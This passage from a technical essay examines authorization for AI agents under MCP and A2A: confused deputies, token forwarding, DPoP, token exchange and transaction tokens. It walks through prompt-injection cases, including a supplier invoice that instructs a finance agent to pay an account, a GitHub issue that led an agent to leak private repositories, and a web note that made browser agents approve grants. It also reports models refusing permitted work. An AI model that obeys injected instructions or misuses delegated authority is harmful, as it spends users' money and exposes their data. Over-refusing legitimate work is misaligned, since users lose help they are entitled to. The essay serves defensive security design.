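1. Alice connects to the store through a legitimate client. The storage company asks whether the document store may read her files, she approves, and the company's authorization server saves a cookie in her browser so that it need not ask again.
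2. An attacker registers a new client with the store and gives an address on the attacker's own website as the place to send authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts the authorization procedure for the new client.
4. Alice clicks it. Her browser presents the cookie to the storage company's authorization server, which recognises the store's ID and skips the approval screen.
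5. The authorization server sends a code to the store, which exchanges it for a token to Alice's files.
6. The store creates a code of its own for the client that started the procedure and redirects Alice's browser to that client's address, which delivers the code to the attacker.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token to the store and can now reach Alice's files through it.

In this attack, the store keeps the storage company's token and issues a different one, as the rules require, so nobody forwards a token. An audience check does not stop the attack because every token has the correct audience.

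This case resembles Hardy's compiler more closely than passthrough does. The store has authority from Alice's earlier approval, and the attacker supplies an address that determines who benefits from that authority, much as the Tymshare customer supplied the name of the billing file. Alice approved access through one client, but the storage company recorded this as approval of the store, and so of every client the store has.

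The store can fix this by asking Alice for approval itself before it sends her to the storage company. It keeps a list of the client IDs that each user has approved. If a client is not on Alice's list, the store shows her a page with the client's name, the access it requests at the storage company, and the address that will receive the code. In the attack above, this page would appear after step 3, and Alice could refuse.

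The Model Context Protocol sets several conditions for making this reliable. The approval page must reject any approval that another website submits in Alice's name, and no other site may display the page inside a frame, where a disguised button could trick her into clicking. The redirect address must match the registered one exactly. The store must also create a random value, called `state`, for each attempt and check it when the browser returns from the storage company. It may set the cookie that holds this value only after Alice approves. If it set the cookie earlier, an attacker could build a link that bypassed the approval page and still passed the check.

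Alice could still approve the wrong client. The attacker chooses the client's name, and a plausible one such as "Invoice Helper" might convince her. The redirect address is better evidence of the client's identity, although many users won't know what it should be.

The June 2025 guidance described the fix in one sentence, which is preserved in Glama's copy, *Security Best Practices*. The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration. Its preferred replacement uses a web address as the client's ID, and the address leads to a file describing the client. This ties a client to a domain, but an attacker can buy a domain and publish a file there, so the store still needs separate consent for each client. The formal rule in the July revision mentions only dynamically registered clients, but the list of approved IDs in the best-practices guidance would cover both kinds.

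### What A2A leaves to the implementer

MCP's rules cover the call from the finance agent to the store. The assistant's earlier call to the finance agent uses A2A, which specifies much less about credentials. A2A keeps identity in the HTTP headers because, as DEV Community explains, it treats agents as ordinary business applications. An agent card can also list the scopes each skill requires.

This lets companies use the login systems and network gateways they already have. But the header does not specify the requested action, and the message may not specify it in a form that software can check. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that an A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants to use, so the finance agent has to infer it from free text. An MCP request includes a tool name, so a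 policy at the document store can allow "read invoice" and block "delete invoice". A policy at the finance agent's entrance has no such name to check, and the scopes on the agent card are only a declaration.

AGNTCY suggests an extension in which callers would declare the operation they intend. The finance agent could use the declaration only to reduce what the caller may do, since otherwise a caller could gain authority by claiming it. The agent would still have to enforce its own policy on the work it actually performs. This extension does not exist yet.

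In A2A, an agent that lacks authority can stop and put its task into the `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` state, with a message explaining what it needs. In Alice's case, the finance agent could pause the summary task and report that it needs access to November's invoices. The assistant would then have to obtain that access. If the assistant were itself working for another agent, it could put its own task into the same state, and the request would move up the delegation chain until it reached a person.

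This gives the finance agent an alternative to forwarding whatever token it has. But A2A does not define what comes back. The working draft that AGNTCY quotes leaves open the scope, format, validity and revocation of the resulting credential. Entering the state does not authorize anything by itself, and agents must not assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task. Its meaning has to come from the agent's own implementation, from whoever issues the credential, or from an extension. (Proposals for negotiating capabilities over A2A would fill part of this gap.)

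Existing products fill the gap differently. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, looks for a second token inside the body of the A2A message and returns a structured challenge if it is missing. *a2a-rust 0.1.0*, a programming library's documentation on Docs.rs, defines a record containing a login address, an authentication method and a list of scopes. An agent built for one format would not automatically handle the other.

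A token in the message body also lacks the protection that A2A provides by sending credentials in headers. The receiving program may give the body to its language model, which should never have access to credentials.

### Tokens that work only with a key

Everything so far has assumed a bearer token. The alternative is a token that requires proof of possession. OAuth has two common methods for this, DPoP (short for "demonstrating proof of possession") and mutual TLS.

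With DPoP, the assistant generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and shows the public one to the authorization server when it requests a token. The authorization server adds a fingerprint of the public key to the token. For each request, the assistant then signs a short statement, called a proof, with its private key. For a call to the finance agent, the proof might contain:

```
{
  "htm": "POST",
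  "htu": "https://finance-agent.example/a2a",
  "iat": 1796118000,
  "jti": "7f3c91",
  "ath": "fingerprint-of-the-access-token"
}
```

The proof contains the HTTP method, the address of the service, the time, an identifier for the proof, and a fingerprint of the token it accompanies. The finance agent verifies the signature and confirms that the signing key matches the key fingerprint in the token. It also checks that the method and address match the request and that the proof is recent. It can store identifiers to detect when someone sends the same proof twice.

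If the finance agent forwards the token and the proof to the document store, the check fails because the proof contains the finance agent's address. The finance agent cannot make a new proof without the assistant's private key. For the same reason, the store can't later use the token to call the finance agent.

Mutual TLS does this through the encrypted connection. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the assistant's certificate into the token, and each service compares it with the certificate the caller used to connect. When the finance agent connects to the store, it uses its own certificate, which does not match the fingerprint in the token.

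Both methods fail if the receiving service ignores the fingerprint, because it will then treat the token as an ordinary bearer token. Neither replaces the audience check, because the key determines who can present a token, not which services should accept it. For example, the assistant could sign a proof for the document store's address and give it to the finance agent along with the token. The proof would be valid, and only the audience check would stop the request.

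Proof of possession does not help if the program that misuses the token also holds the key. Suppose the finance agent obtains its own token for the payment service, bound to its own key. A supplier's invoice contains an injected instruction, the model produces a payment call, and the surrounding program signs a proof for it as for any other call. The payment service correctly verifies that the call came from the finance agent, just as Tymshare's operating system correctly identified the program that was trying to open the billing file.

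The proof also does not distinguish one action from another, because DPoP does not sign the request body. MCP sends every tool call to a server with the same method and to the same address, so the proofs for reading an invoice and deleting one differ only in their time and identifier. Signing the body would prevent someone from altering the call in transit, but the finance agent would still sign the attacker's payment.

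### The case for forwarding

The best defence of forwarding is a comparison with what developers do instead. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) examined the official MCP servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe and found that each received a fixed credential at startup, so every request to that copy of the server used the same identity. The post attributes this to the ban on passthrough combined with the lack of a standard way to send a user's identity onward. Arcade.dev, which sells a product for this problem, likewise lists service accounts with excessive scopes among the common workarounds.

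Such a service account makes the finance agent a classic confused deputy. Suppose Bob, a trainee in accounts, may see only his own region's invoices, and he asks for one from another region. The finance agent requests it with its service account, which can read everything, and the document store releases it. The finance agent could prevent this by checking Bob's permissions itself, but then it needs an accurate copy of the store's rules, and a single missing check exposes every invoice.

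If the finance agent forwards Bob's token, the store can look up what Bob is allowed to see and refuse the request. This is more secure than using the service account because the service that has the data decides based on the permissions of the person who asked. It also needs no extra machinery, and the finance agent has no long-term secrets to store. The design document for the Nextcloud server gives a similar reason for its passthrough mode, which keeps no refresh tokens and suits work that the client directs from start to finish.

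peteski22 defends a more careful version, called validated passthrough. The forwarding server checks a token's issuer, audience and expiry before sending it on, as many API gateways do. In the post's sample code, however, the expected audience is the service behind the server. The token was made for that service all along, whereas Alice's was made for the finance agent.

This difference resolves some of the objections. A token issued for the document store passes the store's audience check without special settings, and the store gains little by keeping it, because other services should reject it. If the authorization server includes only `invoices.read` in the token, the payment scope never leaves the assistant. Both services have validated the token, so neither relies on the other.

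The options compare like this:

| | Broad service account | Alice's existing token, forwarded | Token made for the store, forwarded | Separate token issued to the finance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions the store applies | the finance agent's | Alice's | Alice's | Alice's, if the token names her |
| Passes a strict audience check at the store | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Program that appears in the store's log | finance agent | assistant | assistant | finance agent |
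| Assistant can go around the finance agent | no | yes, if the store ignores the audience | yes | no |
| Secrets the finance agent has to store | one, often long-lived | none | none | possibly one for each user |

Even the careful version has two problems. The assistant has a token that works directly at the store, so it can bypass any limits that the finance agent imposes. The store's log also still omits the finance agent. Within one trust domain (a group of services that one organisation runs under common rules), the company can address both problems by blocking direct network connections from the assistant to the store, and by having services identify themselves to each other with certificates and record the result. Neither measure is easy to arrange between companies.

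peteski22 also asks why anyone would trust an MCP server with a user's data but not with the user's token. One answer is that the two expose different things. If the finance agent mishandles November's invoices, it exposes November's invoices. If it mishandles a token with `invoices.read`, it exposes every invoice Alice can see until the token expires, including those she never asked about.

The comparison with API gateways has a similar weakness. A gateway usually passes along the request that the user's program wrote, so the token it forwards authorizes roughly what that program asked for. But the finance agent uses its model to write new requests after reading text from suppliers, so the same token authorizes any request the model produces within the token's scopes.

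The practical complaints about obtaining separate tokens are stronger. peteski22 notes that scheduled jobs and calls between agents have no user available to open a browser, and that company networks often block internal services from reaching outside login pages. Every MCP server would also have to implement an OAuth client, store tokens securely and renew them. These are good reasons not to make URL mode the only method, but they aren't reasons to reject separate tokens, because an authorization server can also issue one directly to the finance agent without a browser.

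The post proposes adding an optional field to each MCP request for a credential that the server would forward. The token in the header would authorize only the call to the MCP server, and the token in the new field would authorize only the server's call to the next service. This would satisfy the audience rules, but it conflicts with MCP's requirement that a third party's credentials never pass through the client.

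If a company must choose between forwarding tokens and using a broad service account, forwarding seems better for reading invoices, provided the token is issued for the document store, carries only `invoices.read` and expires soon. The case for forwarding is weaker for payments. The payment service would still refuse a request made for Bob, who has no right to pay suppliers, but it would accept one made for Alice, who does, even if a supplier's text had caused the request.

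## How AI agents become confused deputies

A programmer could find the line of code in Hardy's compiler that wrote to whichever file the customer named. The finance agent has no equivalent line because a language model determines the agent's actions based on the text it reads.

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between an agent and a deputy like Hardy's. First, the model chooses actions probabilistically, based on its prompt, so the same task may produce a payment in one run and none in the next. Second, the authority is spread across users, the company that runs the agent, other agents and outside services. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's reply, so the attacker never has to call the agent. When the model chooses an action, the company's instructions, Alice's request and the supplier's invoice are all in one body of text.

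### Who lacks the authority

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition of the agent version. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent's action reaches a resource *s*, and

(user, *s*) ∉ *R* but (agent, *s*) ∈ *R*.

An employee might ask an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also handles administrative work. The same problem arises if the finance agent uses its service account to fetch another region's invoices at Bob's request.

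The injected payment doesn't fit this definition, because Alice, the user, is allowed to pay suppliers. The supplier is the party without authority. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for whether models respect permissions, therefore treats the two situations as separate attacks, using "confused deputy" only where the user lacks the permission and "indirect prompt injection" where the request comes from a document. Surapani and colleagues, however, call prompt injection a variant of the confused deputy, and *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) defines the confused deputy as an agent manipulated by injected content.

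The wider usage seems closer to Hardy's story, in which a Tymshare customer got the compiler to write to a file that the customer had no permission to change. The supplier similarly gets the finance agent to make a payment that the supplier could not make directly. But Bob's case and the supplier's need different defences. Checking Bob's permissions is enough to stop him, but checking Alice's does not stop the supplier's payment, because she is allowed to make it.

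### The invoice case, step by step

Surapani and colleagues describe how a request to summarise invoices can lead to an action that nobody authorised. In their example, the first agent reads hostile text in an inbox and passes the requested action to a finance agent. In Alice's case, the finance agent reads the hostile text itself. Suppose the finance agent has its own valid token for each service it calls, issued on Alice's behalf, so nobody has forwarded a credential.

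| Step | What happens | Who holds which authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice asks the assistant to summarise November's invoices. | Alice may read invoices and pay suppliers. She has asked only for reading. |
| 2 | The assistant hands the job to the finance agent. | The assistant's token permits reading and paying. Only the wording of the request limits the job to reading. |
| 3 | The finance agent fetches the invoices from the document store. | Alice may read them, and the finance agent may read them for her. |
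| 4 | The model processes an invoice in which a dishonest supplier has placed an instruction to pay a certain account. | The supplier may send invoices. It has no authority over the company's money. |
| 5 | The model outputs a payment call, and the surrounding program attaches the token for the payment service. | The finance agent may make payments for Alice. The supplier has chosen this one. |
| 6 | The payment service checks the token and pays. | The service sees the finance agent, acting for Alice, within its scope. |

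Every check at step 6 returns the correct result. The token is genuine and current, it names the payment service as its audience, and Alice has the right to pay suppliers. To refuse, the payment service would need information showing that Alice had asked only for a summary, or that the request to pay came from an invoice.

Surapani and colleagues place these two facts in separate records. A delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and a provenance graph records where content came from and where it may go. The document store belongs in both because the finance agent needs authority to use it and the text it returns may be hostile. They argue that whatever authorizes a call should check both records when the call is made. In the table above, the payment service receives neither record.

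The loss began at step 2. If the token had permitted only reading, the call at step 5 would have failed whatever the model produced. A check at step 5 could also have caught it, but there is a tradeoff in where to put the check. A check near the model has access to the task and the details of the call, but a program may be able to bypass it. A check at the payment service is harder to bypass, but it often has access only to the identity of the credential's holder.

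### What agent software checks by default

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. Mellafe Zuvic examined whether anything checks the specific values in a call, such as the amount and the destination account, after the model produces the call and before the tool runs.

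By default, nothing did. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, which Mellafe Zuvic calls "capability gating". (This is not a capability in Hardy's sense, because it does not tie permission to one resource.) They generally also check that a call has the right form, but a well-formed account number may still belong to an attacker. In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output with an instruction to change a simulated merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change.

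Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar result with partly different frameworks. They considered four threats: an injected instruction that misuses an agent's authority, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task does not need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four by default. The Model Context Protocol's audience rules partly protected against stolen tokens.

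The evidence behind those four verdicts is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its specification. To model common practice in agent frameworks, they also wrote a "default runtime" that passes one broad credential to every agent and lets the model decide what to allow. It failed all four tests, as expected of a design with no check outside the model.

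Their most striking figures come from 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions with a shared bearer credential, and an average of 1.5 when a separate program issued it a narrow token and checked each call. The 8,100 is simply the size of the simulated environment. The useful result is that the narrow token's reach depended on the task and did not grow with the environment. (Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.)

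Siu and colleagues audited four related systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw. None of them gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do. The researchers also found no check that compared a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that led to it. OpenClaw's developers have a reason, since they designed it as a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That design avoids the problem of Bob but not that of the supplier, because even a personal assistant reads documents that other people wrote.

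These audits establish what the software does before a developer adds anything. They can't show how many companies leave it that way.

### Surveys of servers and credentials

*AIP*, a proposal for agent identity (Prakash, 2026), cites the security company Knostic for the frequently repeated figure that a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers found that every one lacked authentication.

Goldberg's original account in *Exposing the Unseen* is narrower. Knostic's researchers found 1,862 servers and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. But the search only found servers that answered a request without credentials, so the result can't show what share of all servers lack a login. The researchers also never called a tool, so they did not learn whether any of the tools required credentials.

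Larger studies from 2026 give proper rates. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems, and confirmed 7,973 live servers by sending each address an MCP handshake. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed source code and ran some of it to test it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites another analysis of open-source servers.

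| Study | Sample | Result | What the sample can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 1,862 servers that answered without a login | All 119 that the team checked listed their tools | Such servers exist, but not how common they are |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers on the public internet | 40.55% used no authentication, 29.00% a static token or API key, 30.45% OAuth | Rates for publicly reachable servers, not for those inside company networks |
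| Analysis cited by Ganesan | 5,205 open-source servers | 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth | What developers publish, not what companies run |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 server projects in Python and JavaScript | In 46.4%, authorization was missing, or the server reused it for later calls | How common the pattern is in code, not how many people it exposes |

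The 8.5% and 30.45% figures for OAuth may both be right. Open-source collections include many small servers that run on one person's machine, and those have less need for a login system than a server on the public internet.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication more closely. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

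They also tested the login procedures of 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. The team tested only servers that let clients register automatically and that it could test from end to end, so the result may not generalize to the other OAuth servers they found. Eighty-one of the 119 also held authorization from another service, such as a Notion server that calls Notion for its users. These 81 are deputies because they act with one party's permission at another party's request.

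The study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to measuring confused deputies directly. They describe "caller identity confusion", in which a server gets permission once and reuses it for later callers. Suppose the document store obtained access to a storage company when Alice first connected. If it reuses that access for every later request, Bob can read Alice's files without stealing any credentials. The pattern was also common among projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. But the sample includes servers that run as local programs, where reusing permission may do no harm if only one person calls the server.

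Static keys have a similar effect later in the chain of calls because they don't identify the user. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, attributes their popularity to OAuth's assumptions that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from a client to a service. Agents often act long after the person has left and call several services in a row. Without changes to OAuth, developers tend to replay the user's token or fall back on a key with broad permissions.

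### Incidents and what caused them

Reports of agent security failures use "confused deputy" loosely. A simple test is to ask who used the credential and whether the service should have accepted the caller. In token theft, the attacker takes the credential and uses it directly. When a check is missing, the service never establishes whether the caller is allowed to have the data. In a confused-deputy fault, the credential stays with its proper holder and the caller is legitimate, but the holder uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.

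An attack on users of GitHub's MCP server in 2025 fits this description. Ganesan, who summarizes published analyses of several incidents, reports that someone posted a malicious issue (a public comment thread) in a public code repository. An agent working for a developer read the issue, then opened the developer's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. The attacker could not read those repositories, but the agent could because its single token covered everything the developer could reach. GitHub received valid requests from an authorized agent, as the payment service does at step 6, so a better login would not have helped. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones.

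In a 2026 attack known as Comment and Control, a crafted pull-request title took over several coding agents that ran automatically on a code host and made them disclose secrets from their own environment through that same host. Getting the agents to reveal the secrets was a confused-deputy attack. Anyone who then used those secrets would be committing ordinary credential theft.

Two other cases in Ganesan's collection involve only theft. In the Nx incident of 2025, malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware ran AI tools it found on those machines to search for secrets, but any program running there could already read the files. The Shai-Hulud worm stole publishing tokens and used them to add copies of itself to its victims' packages. Requiring proof of possession for those tokens might have stopped the worm, because it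 used the stolen tokens from other machines, but would have made no difference in the GitHub case.

Asana's 2025 flaw is harder to classify. Asana, which makes work-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered a bug in it on 4 June. Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other MCP users (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. There was no outside attack. According to SANS NewsBites, the server was offline from 5 to 17 June, and Asana reset every connection to it.

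Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident*, a commentary by a security vendor, calls this a confused deputy. It says the server saved responses and reused them without checking again which organisation was asking. That would be a missing tenant check, where a tenant is one of the customer organisations that share a system. An ordinary question could return another company's data without anyone having to induce the server to do anything. This explanation is uncertain because, as Lyons noted in *The Register*, Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error.

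The open customer database that Zhou and colleagues found is a simpler case of a missing check. The server used its authority over the records on behalf of strangers, but a login requirement alone would have stopped them.

### Whether better models would be enough

There is good evidence that training helps models follow the right instructions instead of the wrong ones. Mellafe Zuvic reports a sandboxed test of 27 models, which measured how often a model attempted an unauthorized action after reading hostile text that presented the action as part of its task. The average rate was 0.189 for 15 flagship models and 0.603 for 12 cheaper ones, and one flagship model made no attempts.

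But Mellafe Zuvic expects companies to use the cheaper models for high-volume work. The rates also depend heavily on how the attacker presents the request. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the hostile text was crude and 45.9% when it fitted the user's task.

The experiment by Siu and colleagues separates a model's judgement from the information it has. They wrote 135 pairs of cases set in a fictional consulting firm. Both cases in a pair have the same request, document and tool, but the action is authorized in only one. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the authorized case and holds back in the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses passes none. In April and May 2026 they tested ten models, first with no information about permissions and then with the user's permissions and a label showing who wrote each document.

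| | No information about permissions | Permissions and source labels | Same, with a perfect external check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed | 5.8% | 49.3% | 62.9% |
| Unauthorized actions that the system prevented | 40% | 86% | 100% |
| Authorized actions completed | 61.0% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

Without the extra information, the model receives identical input for both cases in a pair, so it can pass only by answering the same input in two different ways. The low score in the first column therefore doesn't reflect a lack of intelligence, and no amount of training can fix the problem. OpenClaw and similar systems put their models in this situation.

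Once they had the information, four of the ten models refused between 98% and 100% of unauthorized actions. This is the best evidence for relying on better models, but those four completed only 33% to 61% of the actions they should have carried out. In 22% of 500 such failures reviewed across the models, the model refused because the material was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it.

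An attacker can still exploit a model that refuses 98% of unauthorized requests by making repeated attempts. If the model complies with an unauthorized request with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.02 and 50 invoices that each contain one unauthorized request, that chance is about 64%. Attackers can also study which attempts fail and send better ones.

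Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces the number of bad calls and recommend it as a first filter. They object to using it as the authorization check because a model's refusal is probabilistic, nobody can verify it against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. They add that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what designers want, and models sometimes learn to satisfy the stand-in instead. On this view, a model trained to complete tasks should not also decide whether a call is allowed.

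A check in ordinary code can have bugs too. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's own checker let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because a simple comparison with the spending limit did not catch it. A test suite found the bug, and the corrected code now refuses that value every time. Retraining a model to resist an attack does not guarantee that it will resist that attack every time. The model must also be unable to change the policy, because an injected instruction could otherwise alter the list of approved accounts and defeat the check.

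*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents built on two production models. In all 73 runs without a defence, a two-sentence note on a web page led the agents to approve an access grant, or to register an address for automatic data delivery, that their task had never mentioned. In 70 further runs, the service compared each request with what the user's task had named. The agents still sent the unwanted request every time, and the service refused every one. Runs in which the task did name the action went through normally. The web server belonged to the researchers, so the result shows that the check works when the service knows the user's task. Payment services and document stores usually don't know it.

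External checks can block a bad call but cannot make a model produce a good one, so even the perfect check in Siu and colleagues' experiment left 37% of pairs failing. Better models therefore still help get the work done. The perfect check was also partly hypothetical. When the user lacked permission, it needed only a list of what each user may do, but when a document supplied the instruction, it needed information about which text had caused the call. Systems such as CaMeL try to track this. Without such tracking, the payment service can refuse the supplier's payment only if the credential it receives no longer carries Alice's right to pay.

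## Exchanging the token for a new one at each step

The authorization server that issued Alice's broad token can also exchange it for a narrower one. The finance agent sends the server the token it received and asks for one that works only at the document store. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised this procedure in January 2020. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the request, the response and the fields that record who is acting for whom.

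### The request and the response

The finance agent's request looks like this, with placeholders in angle brackets and the special characters left readable:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.company.example
Authorization: Basic <finance agent's identifier and secret>
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<the token the assistant sent>
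&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=<the finance agent's own token>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=document-store
&scope=invoices.read
```

The subject token represents Alice, on whose behalf the finance agent is making the request. The actor token represents the program that will use the new token. The request names the document store as the audience and leaves out `payments.create`, which the assistant's token includes.

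The authorization server authenticates the finance agent, validates both tokens, and applies the company's policy on what this agent may do for Alice at the document store. If everything passes, it replies:

```
{
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "access_token": "<the new token>",
  "expires_in": 60,
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"
}
```

The new token lasts one minute, as in an example from Jones and colleagues. The server typically issues no refresh token with it, so the finance agent has to request another token if it needs more time.

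The standard makes it optional for each deployment to authenticate the program requesting an exchange. Skipping that step is dangerous because a thief with Alice's token could exchange it for new tokens with the correct audience for services that would have rejected the stolen one.

A program can ask for several audiences and scopes at once, but the request then covers every combination of them. If the finance agent asked for `invoices.read` and `payments.create` at both the document store and the payment service, it would be requesting four permissions, although only two make sense. It can avoid this by making a separate request for each service.

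### Acting as Alice and acting for Alice

The server can issue two kinds of token. With impersonation, the token identifies only Alice, and the document store treats the finance agent as if it were her, within the token's scope and lifetime. With delegation, the finance agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both Alice and the agent. A request without an actor token can produce only an impersonation token. If the request includes an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies the agent.

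A delegation token for Alice's request might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "client_id": "finance-agent",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796118060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is still Alice. The outer `act` field (short for "actor") identifies the program now acting for her, and the `act` field inside it identifies the program that acted before it. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest program innermost. The assistant's original token had no `act` field, but the authorization server can identify the assistant from that token's `client_id`.

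Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token. In Bertocci's format, the `client_id` would still identify the finance agent, but the record would no longer show the assistant. Impersonation suits older services that support only human users. Delegation lets the document store treat Alice and her agents differently. For example, it could let Alice download the whole invoice archive but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her.

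Either kind of token keeps Bob, the trainee who asked for another region's invoices, from getting them. The token names Bob as the subject, so the store applies Bob's permissions, even though the finance agent is allowed to read far more when it works for other people.

### Who may act, and who acted before

A token can also limit who may exchange it. The authorization server could have put this field into the token it first issued to the assistant:

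```
"may_act": { "sub": "finance-agent" }
```

When the finance agent presents that token for exchange, the server compares the field with the subject of the actor token, and the two match. If the document store obtained the token and tried to exchange it, the comparison would fail. Jones and colleagues say a server can use the field this way but do not require it to.

The field is awkward for AI agents because it identifies only one party and the server writes it when it issues the token. When Alice connected her assistant, no one knew which agents it would call. A company might find it easier to keep a list at the authorization server of which programs may exchange tokens and for which services. Neither the field nor the list limits what a permitted program can do with Alice's authority.

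Under the standard, a service that receives the token must base access decisions only on its top-level fields and the current actor. The inner `act` entries, which name earlier actors, are "informational only", so the document store must not treat the assistant's appearance there as a reason to refuse the request.

This rule has a practical justification. The authorization server could already have rejected the assistant when the finance agent presented the assistant's token. If the document store also checked earlier programs, its administrators would have to know about every agent that might precede the finance agent, and the store might refuse valid requests whenever someone added a new one. But under this rule, a company cannot configure its payment service to reject a request because an outside agent handled it earlier. The company has to block such requests at the authorization server,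 as each exchange happens.

### When to narrow the token

After the exchange, the document store cannot make payments with the token it receives, but the finance agent can still make them with the assistant's original token, which includes `payments.create`.

Suppose the dishonest supplier's invoice causes the finance agent's model to produce a payment call. The surrounding program sends the authorization server another exchange request, with the same subject and actor tokens but the payment service as the audience and `payments.create` as the scope. This request is identical to the one the server receives when Alice wants to pay suppliers, so the server issues the token and the payment goes through.

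To prevent this, the assistant also has to exchange its token before it calls the finance agent. The new token has the finance agent as its audience and `invoices.read` as its only scope. The finance agent then has no token that covers payments when it reads the supplier's text. If it requests one, the server can refuse because the subject token doesn't cover payments.

The server needs its own rule against issuing more than the subject token allows, because the standard does not contain one. Jones and colleagues say that a new token might be narrower, but they leave that to policy, so a badly configured server could issue a broader token than the one it received. The assistant also has to request the right scope. Its model chooses the scope from Alice's own words, before any supplier's text is involved, which makes the choice safer than one the finance agent makes later. The model can still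 misunderstand her and request both scopes.

### One token for a whole transaction

A single request may pass through dozens of internal services, so exchanging the token before every call could require dozens of exchanges. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose one exchange at the entrance to a trust domain. A gateway in front of the finance agent would exchange the incoming access token for a transaction token, a signed token that lasts minutes at most. The finance agent, the document store and any service behind them would use that token. A single service in each trust domain issues these tokens.

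Transaction tokens bring back forwarding, but each one is valid only inside the trust domain and is tied to a single transaction. It also contains details of the original call, such as its parameters and purpose, and no service along the way can change them without invalidating the signature. The external access token can stay at the gateway, where fewer programs can leak it.

A transaction token that records the details of the call would help with the dishonest supplier. If the token states that the transaction is for reading November's invoices, the payment service could refuse to pay.

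However, something has to put that statement of purpose into the token. When Alice clicks a button in a web application, the click identifies the operation she chose. A gateway that receives an A2A message would have to infer the purpose from free text. If the inferred purpose is too broad, the statement is of no use to the payment service.

Any internal service that receives a transaction token could replay it to another service before it expires. Tulshibagwale and colleagues reduce this risk by giving each token a short lifetime and a narrow purpose. They also specify that a transaction token does not authenticate the program that sends it, so services need another way to identify their callers, such as certificates. The short lifetime is inconvenient for an agent that works for an hour, because even a long batch job gets only a short-lived token.

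A basic transaction token identifies a user or a program, along with the context of the call. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (IETF, 2026) extends this design with an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for the person or system that set it to work. If the agent operates independently, the token may omit the "principal" field.

### Crossing into another company

Token exchange needs an authorization server that both sides trust. The outside storage company that keeps the document store's files has its own authorization server and no reason to accept tokens from Alice's employer. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, connect the two servers in this way:

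1. The document store finds out which authorization server the storage company uses.
2. It sends Alice's token to her employer's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the storage company's authorization server.
3. Her employer's server returns a signed grant. In the example that Schwenkschuster and colleagues give, it lasts 60 seconds.
4. The document store presents the grant to the storage company's server.
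5. That server checks the signature against keys it has agreed to trust, works out which of its own accounts belongs to Alice, and issues an access token under its own policy.
6. The document store uses that token to fetch the files.

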